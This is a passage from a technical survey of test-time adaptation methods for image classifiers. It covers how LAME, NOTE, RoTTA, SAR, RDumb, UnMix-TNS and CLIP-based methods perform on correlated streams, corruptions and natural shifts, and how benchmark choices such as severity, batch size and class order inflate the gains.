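LAME deliberately uses the order of the stream. Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues proposed it in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (2022) after finding that entropy minimization can fail without visible warning. They ran entropy minimization at three learning rates on batches that each contained one class. Accuracy collapsed in two of the three runs, but entropy alone did not show which ones were failing. Updates made on batches of one class carry over to later batches, so the model also assigns images of other classes to that class. When they tuned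 Tent for one kind of stream and used it on another, it fell as much as 66 points below the unadapted model.

LAME leaves the network unchanged and corrects only its output probabilities, one batch at a time. It starts from the model's probabilities *q* and repeats the following update until the corrected probabilities *z* settle:

$$z_{ik} \propto q_{ik}\,\exp\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,z_{jk}\Big)$$

Here *i* and *j* are images in the batch and *k* is a class. The weight *w*<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if the two images are near neighbors in the network's feature space and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model gives an image probabilities of 0.45 for "dog" and 0.55 for "cat", and its three neighbors each have 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat". The update multiplies 0.45 by e<sup>2.7</sup> and 0.55 by e<sup>0.3</sup>, then rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives "dog" a probability of 0.90. The update helps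 if neighbors usually share a class, which is far more likely in a batch of 64 images from a few classes than in a shuffled batch from 1,000 classes.

LAME gained 6.7 points on average on streams of video frames or of images grouped by class. Its largest gain was 15 points, on ImageNet-V2 sorted by class, although almost no method gains anything on the shuffled version. It did not help on shuffled streams with balanced classes, and at worst it scored about half a point below the unadapted model. It lost more in Gong and colleagues' tests, 1.8 points on CIFAR-10-C and 2.2 on CIFAR-100-C.

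Boudiaf and colleagues also tried to make the competing methods safer. Following Burns and Steinhardt's result, they allowed each method to adapt only the first half of the network. They then chose the single setting for each method that had the best average over 12 validation streams. On the test streams, none of the four methods that change the network beat the original ResNet-50 by more than 0.1 point on average, and Tent did 2.3 points worse.

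On correlated streams, LAME can reach lower errors than correcting the images could plausibly achieve. In *Un-Mixing Test-Time Normalization Statistics*, Tomar, Vray and colleagues (2024) report an error of 3.8% for LAME on a correlated stream that combined all 15 CIFAR-100-C corruptions, compared with 46.5% for the source model. Even on uncorrupted CIFAR-100 images, the different network in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark has an error of about 30%. Gains like LAME's depend on long runs of one class, so a result from a correlated stream needs a shuffled control before it can be interpreted as robustness to corruption.

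### Balanced memories

Gong and colleagues' method, NOTE, is designed to make a correlated stream resemble a shuffled one. It keeps a memory of 64 past images, balanced by predicted class, and adapts on these images instead of the latest batch. When the memory is full, a new image from a less common class replaces a random one from the most common class.

NOTE also changes normalization so that a prediction does not depend on the rest of the batch. For each image and channel, it compares the image's own mean with the stored mean and corrects the stored one only if the difference is too large to be due to chance. Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 1, a standard deviation of 2 and 64 positions. The mean of 64 random values would have a standard deviation of 2/√64 = 0.25, and NOTE allows a difference of up to four times that, or 1. If an image's mean is 1.8, NOTE uses the stored mean. If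 fog raises the image's mean to 3.5, the difference of 2.5 exceeds the limit by 1.5, so NOTE uses a mean of 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. It corrects the variance in the same way.

This normalization alone gave an error of 24.6% on CIFAR-10-C, whether or not the stream was shuffled. The memory alone, with ordinary batch normalization, gave 27.5% on the correlated stream and 25.8% on the shuffled one. The two together gave 21.1% and 20.1%, respectively.

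On shuffled data, NOTE's error was 2.3 points higher than CoTTA's on CIFAR-10-C and 6.1 points higher than Tent's on CIFAR-100-C, though it was the lowest on ImageNet-C. If the operator knows that the stream is shuffled, NOTE can drop the memory and learn faster, which lowers its error on CIFAR-10-C to 17.6%. NOTE's other drawback is that it changes how the network is trained before deployment. Gong and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks with the new normalization and fine-tuned the ImageNet network for 30 epochs on the original training images, so this form of NOTE cannot be applied directly to an arbitrary pretrained model. When Zhao and colleagues ran NOTE on a network with ordinary batch normalization, its error on correlated CIFAR-10-C was 25.7%, compared with 21.8% for a network trained in NOTE's way.

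Yuan, Xie and Li (2023), in *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, combined correlated classes with a corruption that changes over time, as when a car drives from sunshine into rain. Their method, RoTTA, also keeps a class-balanced memory but gives priority to recent images with confident predictions. It normalizes with a running average that starts at the stored statistics and moves slowly toward those of the memory. A teacher model that lags behind the adapted one supplies the training targets, and older images get less weight.

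RoTTA's average error was lower than that of the best earlier method by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10-C and 5.5 on CIFAR-100-C, but by only 2.2 on DomainNet, the natural shift. A follow-up, *Generalized Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Continuous Dynamic Scenarios* (2023), trained models on one of DomainNet's six styles and tested them on the other five in sequence. BN adaptation, a simple method, raised the average error from 77.3% to 96.4%. On shuffled streams from the smaller version of DomainNet, it had produced an average gain of 2.3 points.

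### Mixed corruptions and tiny batches

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, studied three conditions common in real streams: several corruptions at once, batches as small as one image, and a class mix that changes over time. They attribute much of the instability to batch normalization, because all three conditions distort the batch's mean and variance. Networks that normalize within each image were more stable under all three.

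These networks can still collapse under entropy minimization, even on a shuffled stream. Niu and colleagues ran Tent on a ResNet-50 with group normalization, using images with Gaussian noise. Tent worked well at severity 3, but at severity 5 the model came to assign every image to the same class. As the collapse began, the gradients grew suddenly and then shrank almost to zero, because fully confident predictions have no entropy left to reduce.

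Their method, SAR, first skips images with high entropy. For the rest, it minimizes the worst entropy within a small distance ρ of the current parameters θ:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} \; H(x;\theta+\epsilon)$$

SAR moves the parameters a small step in the direction that raises entropy, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. This favors regions where entropy is low for all nearby parameters, so one bad update does less damage. SAR also restores the source model's parameters when a running average of the entropy falls below a small threshold.

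SAR's reset improves accuracy for some networks. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) tested the parts of SAR on ImageNet-C with an extremely uneven class mix. The reset raised a vision transformer's average accuracy from 54.5% to 58.2%, because the other parts did not prevent collapse on snow and frost. With single-image batches, it raised accuracy from 55.7% to 56.4%. But SAR still fails on networks with ordinary batch normalization. On correlated CIFAR-10-C, Zhao and colleagues measured a 79.6% error for SAR, about the same as for BN adaptation alone.

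### Streams of a million images

A method that works well on a short stream can still collapse on a long one. *RDumb* (2023), an earlier paper led by Press, introduced the benchmark CCC (continually changing corruptions), in which one ImageNet corruption gradually turns into another over a very long stream. ETA, which is EATA without its safeguard against forgetting, showed no sign of collapse on a sequence of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions but collapsed on the medium and hard versions of CCC. The accuracy of SLR, a method Mummadi and colleagues proposed in 2021, fell almost to chance on the hard version.

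The paper's own method, RDumb, minimizes entropy with filters like EATA's and restores the source model every 1,000 steps. It beat all earlier methods on CCC and on two shorter sequences of corruptions. With a vision transformer, its accuracy was 11.7 points higher than EATA's on CCC and 10.9 points higher on the ImageNet-C sequence. Because regularly discarding everything learned worked better than more elaborate protection against drift, much of what the other methods learned over long periods must have been useless or harmful. All of these sequences consist of synthetic corruptions, so the results do not show how resets would affect a long natural shift.

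Resetting the model on a fixed schedule can discard useful changes or happen too late. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) therefore resets the model when its predictions change abruptly. The best version keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the entropy of these predictions, and resets when a new value lies more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. For example, if the mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.4, an entropy of 3.2 triggers a reset.

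Mishra ran a ResNet-50 on nine CCC streams of a million images each. Average accuracy was 16.8% without adaptation, 41.6% with RDumb and 44.2% with the new method. The gain over RDumb was 5.7 points on the streams where the corruption changed fastest and 0.5 where it changed slowest. Partial resets, which move the parameters partway back to the source model, did no better than RDumb. The 2.6-point average gain also depends on tuning. Mishra compared thresholds on the same benchmark, and a threshold of 3.0 would have cut the gain to 1.2 points. He notes that entropy may be an unreliable signal when the class mix is very uneven, so the method may not suit correlated streams.

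### Keeping several sets of statistics

Tomar and colleagues' method, UnMix-TNS, works without storing images. Each normalization layer keeps several sets of statistics, which start as random variations on the stored statistics. When an image arrives, the layer finds the sets most similar to the image's own statistics, updates mainly those, and normalizes with the average of all the sets.

Suppose a layer keeps four means for a channel, 0, 2, 4 and 6, and a long run of similar images has a mean of 6. BN adaptation would normalize with 6, but UnMix-TNS uses the average of the four, which is 3, so the run does not distort the result. If fog adds 3 to every image, the run has a mean of 9 and the average becomes 3.75, although the correct value is now 6. The other three means adjust to the fog only when images that match them arrive, so the method that protects against correlated classes also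 corrects the shift more slowly.

The next table compares this approach with only the normalization steps of NOTE and RoTTA. It shows Tomar and colleagues' top-1 errors in percent on correlated streams. In the last three columns, each stream mixes all 15 corruptions.

| Normalization | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10-C, mixed | CIFAR-100-C, mixed | ImageNet-C, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
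| Stored statistics | 43.5 | 46.5 | 82.0 | 43.5 | 46.5 | 82.0 |
| BN adaptation | 76.0 | 81.6 | 83.2 | 79.2 | 94.3 | 96.6 |
| NOTE's | 29.1 | 55.7 | 85.0 | 29.1 | 55.7 | 85.0 |
| RoTTA's | 54.3 | 44.6 | 71.3 | 77.3 | 82.4 | 91.1 |
| UnMix-TNS | 27.0 | 39.2 | 70.6 | 41.9 | 50.1 | 84.3 |

With one corruption at a time, UnMix-TNS has the lowest error on all three benchmarks. On mixed corruptions, none of the four alternatives beats the stored statistics on CIFAR-100-C or ImageNet-C.

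Combining UnMix-TNS with ROID lowered the error on CIFAR-100-C from 39.2% to 14.0% with one corruption at a time. ROID multiplies each prediction by an estimate of how common the class is in the batch, which *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) describes as

$$\bar{p} = \frac{\hat{p}+\gamma}{1+\gamma N}$$

where *p̂* is the average prediction over the batch, *N* the number of classes and γ a smoothing constant (unrelated to the scale in batch normalization). If the average is nearly even, ROID smooths it strongly so that no class gains an advantage. Like LAME, this correction uses the order of the stream as evidence about the labels. With ordinary BN adaptation, ROID's error on the same stream was 77.7%, because the average prediction is a poor guide to the class mix when most predictions are wrong.

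In 2024, Wang, Chi and colleagues, in *Distribution Alignment for Fully Test-Time Adaptation with Dynamic Online Data Streams*, took the opposite approach to BN adaptation. Instead of fitting the statistics to each batch, they train γ and β to bring the features of the test images back to the averages measured on the training data. For each of the *C* channels, the loss compares the mean *m* and variance *d*² of the test features (*T*) with those of the training features (*S*):

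$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\Big(\big|m^T_j-m^S_j\big|+\big|d^{2\,T}_j-d^{2\,S}_j\big|\Big)$$

Every batch has the same target, whereas under entropy minimization a batch of ships and a batch of frogs move the model toward different targets. The shared target is still wrong for each batch, since the features of ships should differ from the average over all classes. If the updates are small, these errors may partly cancel as the classes change.

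The method improved on earlier ones by about 6 points on correlated streams from CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, and it performed about as well on shuffled data. It needs feature averages computed on the training images before deployment, so it can't be used with a model distributed without them.

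## How the backbone changes the gain

Most of the large gains so far were measured on ResNets with batch normalization, trained on ordinary photographs. These networks do badly on corrupted images before adaptation, so adaptation may mainly repair a weakness that a more robust network would not have. If so, the difference in gain between corruptions and natural shifts is partly due to this family of networks, and it should shrink in networks that are already robust before adaptation.

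### Batch, group and layer normalization

Layer normalization, which transformers use, normalizes across all the features of one image patch. Like group normalization, it stores no statistics that could go out of date. Both still have a scale γ and a shift β, which entropy minimization can train.

In 2021, Rusak and colleagues compared two versions of a 26-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10-C. Entropy minimization lowered the error from 25.8% to 13.1% with batch normalization, but only from 18.6% to 18.0% with group normalization. Of the 12.7 points that the batch-normalized network gained, 7.2 only brought it level with the unadapted group-normalized one. More than half of the gain therefore repaired a weakness of batch normalization, though after adaptation the batch-normalized network had the lower error.

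It does not always do better. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2023 with more methods and with vision transformers. The table shows top-1 error in percent at severity 5, with all methods running online.

| Network | Normalization | Test set | Source model | Tent | SAR | SHOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-26 | batch | CIFAR-10-C | 44.3 | 21.7 | 21.9 | 21.0 |
| ResNet-26 | group | CIFAR-10-C | 30.9 | 36.8 | 29.4 | 20.8 |
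| ViT-Small | layer | CIFAR-10-C | 14.2 | 8.1 | 8.7 | 7.4 |
| ResNet-50 | batch | ImageNet-C | 82.4 | 61.9 | 59.1 | 62.4 |
| ResNet-50 | group | ImageNet-C | 70.4 | 76.8 | 58.0 | 63.1 |
| ViT-Base | layer | ImageNet-C | 66.9 | 43.3 | 37.8 | 47.6 |

On ImageNet-C, SHOT gains 20.0 points on the ResNet-50 with batch normalization and 7.3 on the one with group normalization, but almost all of that difference comes from the gap between their scores before adaptation. After adaptation, the two ResNet-50s are 0.7 points apart. The two ResNet-26s are 0.2 points apart on CIFAR-10-C after adaptation with SHOT.

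Tent made both group-normalized ResNets worse, and the results for single corruptions suggest that it fails when the starting error is high. On CIFAR-10-C, the group-normalized ResNet-26 had a starting error above 40% on five corruptions (the three kinds of noise, glass blur and pixelation). Tent raised the error on all five, for example from 56.1% to 86.4% on Gaussian noise. On the other ten, it lowered the error (from 25.1% to 16.4% on zoom blur, for example) or left it unchanged. A batch-normalized network has some protection against this failure, because the new statistics lower its error first.

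Large gains do not require batch normalization. ViT-Base has no stored batch statistics to correct, yet Tent lowered its error on ImageNet-C by 23.6 points, compared with 20.5 points for ResNet-50, which uses batch normalization. The transformers differ from the ResNets in much more than normalization, so the table cannot show which difference affects the gain.

### Pretraining and augmentation

Augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its images, can also make it robust before adaptation. AugMix blends several randomly altered versions of a picture, PixMix blends pictures with fractals and similar patterns, and DeepAugment passes pictures through image-processing networks with randomly distorted weights. Rusak and colleagues applied robust pseudo-labeling to networks trained in different ways. The table shows mCE on ImageNet-C.

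| Network | Training | Unadapted | Adapted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.7 | 50.5 | 26.2 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet with DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 41.7 | 11.9 |
| ResNeXt-101 | ImageNet | 66.6 | 43.2 | 23.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 3.5 billion Instagram images | 51.7 | 40.9 | 10.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | ImageNet with DeepAugment and AugMix | 44.5 | 34.8 | 9.7 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalization | BigTransfer | 55.0 | 54.4 | 0.6 |

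Better training cuts the gain from adaptation by more than half, but the better-trained network still has lower error afterwards. The benefits of pretraining and adaptation overlap, as two ResNeXt-101s trained without augmentation show. The one pretrained on Instagram images had an mCE 14.9 points lower than the ordinary one before adaptation and 2.3 points lower after it. BN adaptation alone lowered the ordinary network's mCE from 66.6 to 56.8 but did not help the pretrained one, so pseudo-labeling must have corrected something other than the batch-norm statistics in that network.

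BigTransfer is a family of ResNets that Google pretrained on very large image collections. Its ResNet-50 starts at about the same mCE as the ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix, but it gains only 0.6 points, compared with 11.9 for the other model, and entropy minimization makes it 1.4 points worse. Its robust starting point therefore cannot explain the small gain. Group normalization is the likelier cause, given the CIFAR-10-C results, but Rusak and colleagues could not confirm this because nobody had released BigTransfer weights with batch normalization.

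Zhao and colleagues studied augmentation more systematically by training a ResNet-26 on CIFAR-10 under five policies: no augmentation, random crops and flips, MixUp (which blends pairs of images and their labels), AugMix and PixMix. They saved the network at many points during training and adapted each saved copy. AugMix and PixMix raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C before adaptation, but adaptation then added little, far less than for networks trained with ordinary augmentation or none. The fully trained AugMix and PixMix networks still had the highest accuracy after adaptation. A second convolutional network and a small transformer showed the same pattern.

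Zhao and colleagues list this as a pitfall, a good training practice that harms adaptation. The smaller gain is harmless if the goal is an accurate model. Gain is measured relative to the source model, so it shrinks when training has already removed errors that adaptation would have corrected. Rusak and colleagues found that a small WideResNet trained with AugMix gained 2.7 points on CIFAR-10-C and ended at 8.5% error, while a WideResNet sixteen times its size, trained without AugMix, gained 13.2 points and ended at 13.3%.

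The effect of augmentation on natural shifts is more directly relevant to the gap. Rusak and colleagues also adapted both ResNet-50s to the styles of ImageNet-D. The table shows the gains from robust pseudo-labeling, in points of top-1 error.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Real photographs | Paintings | Clip art | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2.8 | 7.3 | 12.4 | 9.0 | 7.9 |
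| ImageNet with DeepAugment and AugMix | 2.7 | 5.3 | 11.4 | 13.9 | 8.3 |

Augmentation cut the gain on ImageNet-C by more than half, but the average gain on these four styles stayed about the same, and the gain on sketches rose by almost five points. For the augmented network, the gain on sketches was at least as large as the gain on corruptions. (The units differ, but 11.9 points of mCE correspond to fewer than 11.9 points of top-1 error.) Schneider and colleagues found a similar pattern for BN adaptation on an augmented ResNeXt-101. Part of the gap therefore depends on using a source model trained without distorted images.

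### Vision transformers

Large gains do not require a fragile ResNet. The clearest evidence comes from Yu and colleagues (2023), whose ViT-B/16 classified 31.6% of ImageNet-C correctly at severity 5. EATA raised this to 64.8% by training only the layer normalization parameters γ and β. The ViT started with higher accuracy than their ResNet-50 and gained more. EATA removed 49% of the ViT's errors, compared with 37% of the ResNet-50's.

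The transformer was also less stable. Tent raised its average accuracy to 51.1%, but lowered its accuracy on frost from 26.6% to 20.0% and raised it on snow by only 2.9 points. After ten passes over the data, accuracy fell to 0.9% on snow and 0.5% on frost. On frost, SAR reached 40.1% and EATA reached 66.2%. CoTTA ended at 2.9% on snow. NRC, one of the two offline methods that did best on natural shifts with convolutional networks, lowered the transformer's average accuracy from 31.6% to 13.6%.

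These numbers also make an apparent exception to the gap less certain. With EATA, Marsden and colleagues' ViT-B/16 gained between 10 and 11 points on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-Sketch. With the same architecture and method, Yu and colleagues' model gained 33.2 points on ImageNet-C. The two source models differ (60.2% error against 68.4%), but the lack of a reset between corruptions may also have reduced Marsden and colleagues' gain on ImageNet-C. Yu and colleagues did not test their transformer on natural shifts, so their benchmark cannot show whether the exception is real.

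Transformers also tolerate larger changes to their weights than convolutional networks do. On ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions, Rusak and colleagues lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 69.5 to 48.9 by training only γ and β, and to 51.5 by training every weight. Training every weight worked better for a small transformer, a ViT-S/16 pretrained with DINO, a method in which a student network learns to match the outputs of a slowly changing teacher. They continued the DINO training on the test images, and the mCE on the 15 test corruptions fell from 62.3 to 51.8 when they trained small scale-and-shift layers and to 43.5 when they trained all the weights. Updating every weight could matter for natural shifts, where the methods with the largest gains on DomainNet update the whole network, but this comparison covers only ImageNet-C.

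### Adapting CLIP to one image at a time

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has no fixed list of classes. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together on pairs of images and captions so that an image's feature vector lies close to that of its own caption. To classify a photograph, a user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a tortoise", and CLIP computes

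$$q_c = \frac{\exp(z\cdot t_c/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(z\cdot t_k/\tau)}$$

where *z* is the image's feature vector, *t*<sub>c</sub> the vector of the caption for class *c*, and τ a fixed temperature. The captions do the work of the last layer in an ordinary classifier, so changing their wording changes the classifier.

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), which Shu, Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses this to adapt to a single image. It makes 63 strongly altered copies of the image and one weakly altered copy, classifies all 64, and keeps the copies with the lowest entropy. It then averages the probabilities of the copies it kept and adjusts the prompt (the vectors that stand for "a photo of a") to lower the entropy of that average:

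$$\min_{\text{prompt}} \; H\Big(\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B} q(x)\Big)$$

*B* is the set of kept copies. TPT then classifies the weakly altered copy with the new prompt and returns to the original prompt for the next image.

Averaging the copies' predictions before computing the entropy rewards agreement between copies. Suppose one copy gives "tortoise" a probability of 0.9 and another gives "sea turtle" 0.9, with the remaining 0.1 on the other class. Each prediction has an entropy of about 0.33, but their average is an even split, with an entropy of 0.69. If both copies gave "tortoise" 0.9, the average would have an entropy of about 0.33. Lowering the entropy of the average therefore pushes the prompt toward wordings under which the copies agree.

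In 2024 Farina, Franchi and colleagues argued that this tuning hardly changes which class the average favors, and proposed ZERO, which omits the tuning. ZERO makes the same kind of altered copies, keeps the ones with confident predictions, and counts each one's most probable class as a vote. It is named for setting the temperature to zero, which moves all of a copy's probability onto its top class, so averaging is the same as counting votes. It computes no gradients and needs 1.6 gigabytes of memory on ImageNet, compared with 14.7 for TPT.

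*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested both methods, along with more than a dozen others, under identical conditions. The table gives the accuracy in percent of the unadapted CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder, and below it each method's gain in percentage points. ECALP (2025) links test images and captions in a graph so that similar images can share labels, which means it learns from the stream of test images rather than from a single image.

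| | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unadapted | 66.7 | 60.8 | 74.0 | 47.8 | 46.2 |
| TPT | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| ZERO | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 12.0 | 2.4 |
| ECALP | 2.7 | 0.6 | 1.8 | −0.4 | 4.7 |

With this encoder, ZERO beats TPT on all five test sets, so the altered copies and the vote matter more than the tuning. But with CLIP's ResNet-50, TPT beats ZERO on every set except ImageNet-A.

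These results reverse the order of gains seen with ordinary ResNets. ImageNet-V2, where almost no method gained anything, now gains about three points, and ImageNet-A, where a ResNet-50 stayed at chance, gains the most. But TPT and ZERO gain almost as much on the ordinary ImageNet validation set as on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, so most of their gain on those three is a general improvement in classification that does not depend on the shift. ImageNet-A is the exception, possibly because some altered copies are crops that enlarge an object the model would otherwise miss, although the benchmark does not test this. With SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP that Google trained with a different loss, ZERO gained even more on ImageNet-A (16.8 points) but lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 0.1 points.

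Fine-tuning CLIP beforehand shrinks the gain, as augmentation does for ResNets. *The Illusion of Progress* averaged accuracy over ten datasets of specific subjects, such as cars, flowers and satellite images. TPT raised accuracy by 2.0 points on the original CLIP with a ResNet-50 and by 0.9 points after CoOp, which learns a prompt from labeled ImageNet images. It lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on TeCoA, a version of CLIP trained to withstand deliberately misleading inputs. Unlike the augmented ResNets, the CoOp model was also less accurate after adaptation, at 57.1% against 57.8% for the original CLIP.

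### CLIP on corruptions and natural shifts

The benchmark contains no corrupted images, so it cannot show whether CLIP has the same gap. *CLIPTTA* (Lafon, Vargas Hakim and colleagues, 2025) tested one CLIP model, with a ViT-B/16 encoder, on both kinds of shift. It trained the encoder's γ and β for ten steps on each batch of 128 images and never reset the encoder.

They argue that entropy minimization suits ordinary classifiers, whose training also concerns one image and its class, but not CLIP, whose training compares all the images and captions in a batch. Their loss copies that comparison. It gives every image in the batch the caption of its predicted class and computes how well image *i* matches the caption of image *j*:

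$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(z_i\cdot \hat t_j/\tau)}{\sum_{l=1}^{N}\exp(z_i\cdot \hat t_l/\tau)}$$

where *N* is the batch size and *t̂*<sub>j</sub> the vector of the caption assigned to image *j*. The loss is the entropy of these probabilities, summed over the batch. The formula looks like CLIP's own, but the sum in the denominator runs over the images in the batch instead of the classes.

This difference protects against collapse. If the model predicts "dog" for every image, all *N* captions are the same and every *p*<sub>ij</sub> equals 1/*N*, whatever the images show. The entropy is then fixed at log *N*, so its gradient is zero and the model stops changing. Tent instead keeps making the shared class more probable. The full method, CLIPTTA, adds both a term that favors an even spread of predictions over the classes and a memory of confident past images.

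The table gives CLIP's accuracy in percent and the gains in percentage points. TDA changes no parameters; it stores past images with confident or uncertain predictions and compares new images with them. VisDA-C tests the shift from computer-rendered objects to photographs, and the last column averages over a set of ImageNet variants.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C | VisDA-C | PACS | Office-Home | ImageNet variants |
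|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unadapted | 60.2 | 35.2 | 25.5 | 87.1 | 96.1 | 82.5 | 59.4 |
| Tent | −3.8 | −3.8 | −7.9 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| SAR | 7.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| TDA | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 5.6 |
| CLIPTTA | 20.5 | 17.4 | 15.6 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 4.0 |

CLIPTTA gains 15.6 to 20.5 points on corruptions and 1.4 to 4.0 points on natural shifts, a gap as wide as the one for ResNets. Part of the gap arises because CLIP already made few errors on some natural shifts. On PACS, the 1.4-point gain removed 36% of CLIP's errors, a larger share than the 21% removed on ImageNet-C. But on the ImageNet variants, where CLIP's error rate was 40.6%, CLIPTTA removed only about 10% of the errors.

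Results for the other methods show that the gap depends on what a method changes. Tent harms CLIP on corruptions and helps slightly on natural shifts, the reverse of the usual order. TDA does best on the ImageNet variants, where it benefited from settings tuned for each dataset, and gains little on ImageNet-C. Lafon and colleagues also report that TPT loses 0.9 to 2.2 points on the three corruption benchmarks, but these figures are identical to the ones they report for RoTTA. One of the two rows is probably a copying error, so the effect of prompt tuning on corruptions remains uncertain.

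Tent lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-C, which is surprising because it gained 19.5 points for Yu and colleagues' ViT-B/16, which was trained with an ordinary classification loss. Lafon and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between entropy and CLIP's training. Replacing Tent's loss function with theirs, without the extra term or the memory, raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 17.6% to 40.3%, so the loss function matters. But its resemblance to CLIP's training may not be the reason, since it also stops changing the model when one class takes over. Tent also had many chances to collapse because it took ten steps per batch without a reset. On CIFAR-10-C, it turned more than 30% of the initially correct predictions into errors, while CLIPTTA turned fewer than 7%. SAR also minimizes entropy, yet it gained accuracy on all three corruption benchmarks.

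Lafon and colleagues also adapted CLIP to clean images, which makes it possible to distinguish correcting for a shift from improving CLIP in general. CLIPTTA raised accuracy on the ImageNet validation set from 66.7% to 69.6%, a gain of 2.9 points, compared with 4.0 on the ImageNet variants and 15.6 on ImageNet-C. CLIP never trained on ImageNet's labels, so adaptation can help even on clean images. Subtracting the clean-image gain leaves about one point on the natural shifts and nearly thirteen on the corruptions.

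## Benchmark choices that make adaptation look better

Tests on ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C usually have eight features that favor adaptation, but not all of them can explain why adaptation gains less on natural shifts. Experimenters also shuffle ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, process them in large batches and set no limit on computing time. A feature that both kinds of test share contributes to the gap only if it helps adaptation more on corruptions than on natural shifts.

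Researchers have varied most of these features one at a time. For example, *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2024) examines computing time. The table gives one result for each feature.

| Feature | How it helps adaptation | Result of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| One corruption at a time | One mean and variance per channel suits every image | Schneider and colleagues mixed the corruptions, and BN adaptation's gain fell from 11.5 points to 0.2 |
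| Highest severity | The source model makes more errors that adaptation can correct | In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Tent gained 24.9 points at severity 5 and 4.0 at severity 1 |
| Balanced classes | The class mix does not move the batch mean | Burns and Steinhardt removed classes, and accuracy after BN adaptation fell from 83.6% to below 50% |
| Shuffled order | Every batch holds a random mix of classes | Gong and colleagues sent classes in bursts, and a gain of 20.7 points became a loss of 31.1 |
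| Large batches | Estimates of the mean and variance are steadier | In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, BN adaptation gained 15.1 points with batches of 512 and 13.8 with batches of 32 |
| Unchanged image content | Objects, poses and class frequencies stay as they were in the clean images | The main benchmark studies all filter the standard test images |
| Fragile source model | Adaptation corrects errors that better training would have prevented | Rusak and colleagues measured a gain of 26.2 points of mCE for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 11.9 for one trained on distorted images |
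| Unlimited computing time | Slow methods can adapt to every batch | Alfarra and colleagues limited the time, and Tent's gain on ImageNet-C fell from 24.7 points to 20.4 |

More severe corruption gives adaptation more errors to correct, and on CIFAR-10-C Tent also corrected a larger share of them. The source model got 13.1% of images wrong at severity 1 and 43.5% at severity 5. Tent removed 30% of the errors at severity 1 and 57% at severity 5. Papers that report only severity 5 therefore show adaptation at its best.

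Batch size probably matters more with 1,000 classes than on CIFAR-10-C, where even 32 images include most of the ten classes. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) used batches of 10 and found that Tent, at its best settings, gained 13.4 points on ImageNet-C and 2.8 on ImageNet-R. Alfarra and colleagues, whose ResNet-50 had the same starting errors, measured gains of 24.7 and 5.7 points with larger batches. The gains with small batches were roughly half as large on both test sets, so the ratio of the ImageNet-C gain to the ImageNet-R gain changed little.

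Image content is the hardest feature to assess. Zhao, Cygert, Alfarra and their colleagues all use filtered copies of standard test images as their corrupted images, so their results cannot show whether adaptation would remove a filter equally well from unfamiliar pictures. Applying ImageNet-C's filters to ImageNet-V2 or ImageNet-Sketch would test this.

Some methods, such as AdaContrast and MEMO, have a further advantage on corruption benchmarks because they learn from altered copies of the test images. Cygert and colleagues point out that some of these alterations were also used to make ImageNet-C and CIFAR-100-C. A method that trains a network to ignore blur will do well on blurred images, but that result is little evidence of how well it will do on drawings.

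Most corruption benchmarks also don't return to clean images after adaptation. Rusak and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 to ImageNet-C at severity 5 with entropy minimization, then tested it on clean ImageNet images with the normalization statistics corrected for those images. Accuracy was 68.0%, compared with 74.2% before adaptation. Alfarra and colleagues ran all the corruptions in a row without a reset, followed by the clean images. Error rose over the sequence for Tent and SHOT, while EATA and SAR, which skip uncertain images, were more stable.

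### Learning rate and number of steps

Tent requires choosing hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (the size of each update) and the number of updates per batch. Without labels, there is no direct way to check whether these choices are good. Zhao and colleagues tried 25 combinations on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise. The table gives Tent's accuracy in percent for 15 of them.

| Learning rate | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps |
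|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 67.2 | 71.3 | 72.5 |
| 0.001 | 69.6 | 73.4 | 73.7 |
| 0.005 | 73.3 | 70.8 | 33.7 |
| 0.01 | 66.7 | 38.5 | 30.5 |
| 0.05 | 26.7 | 16.9 | 19.4 |

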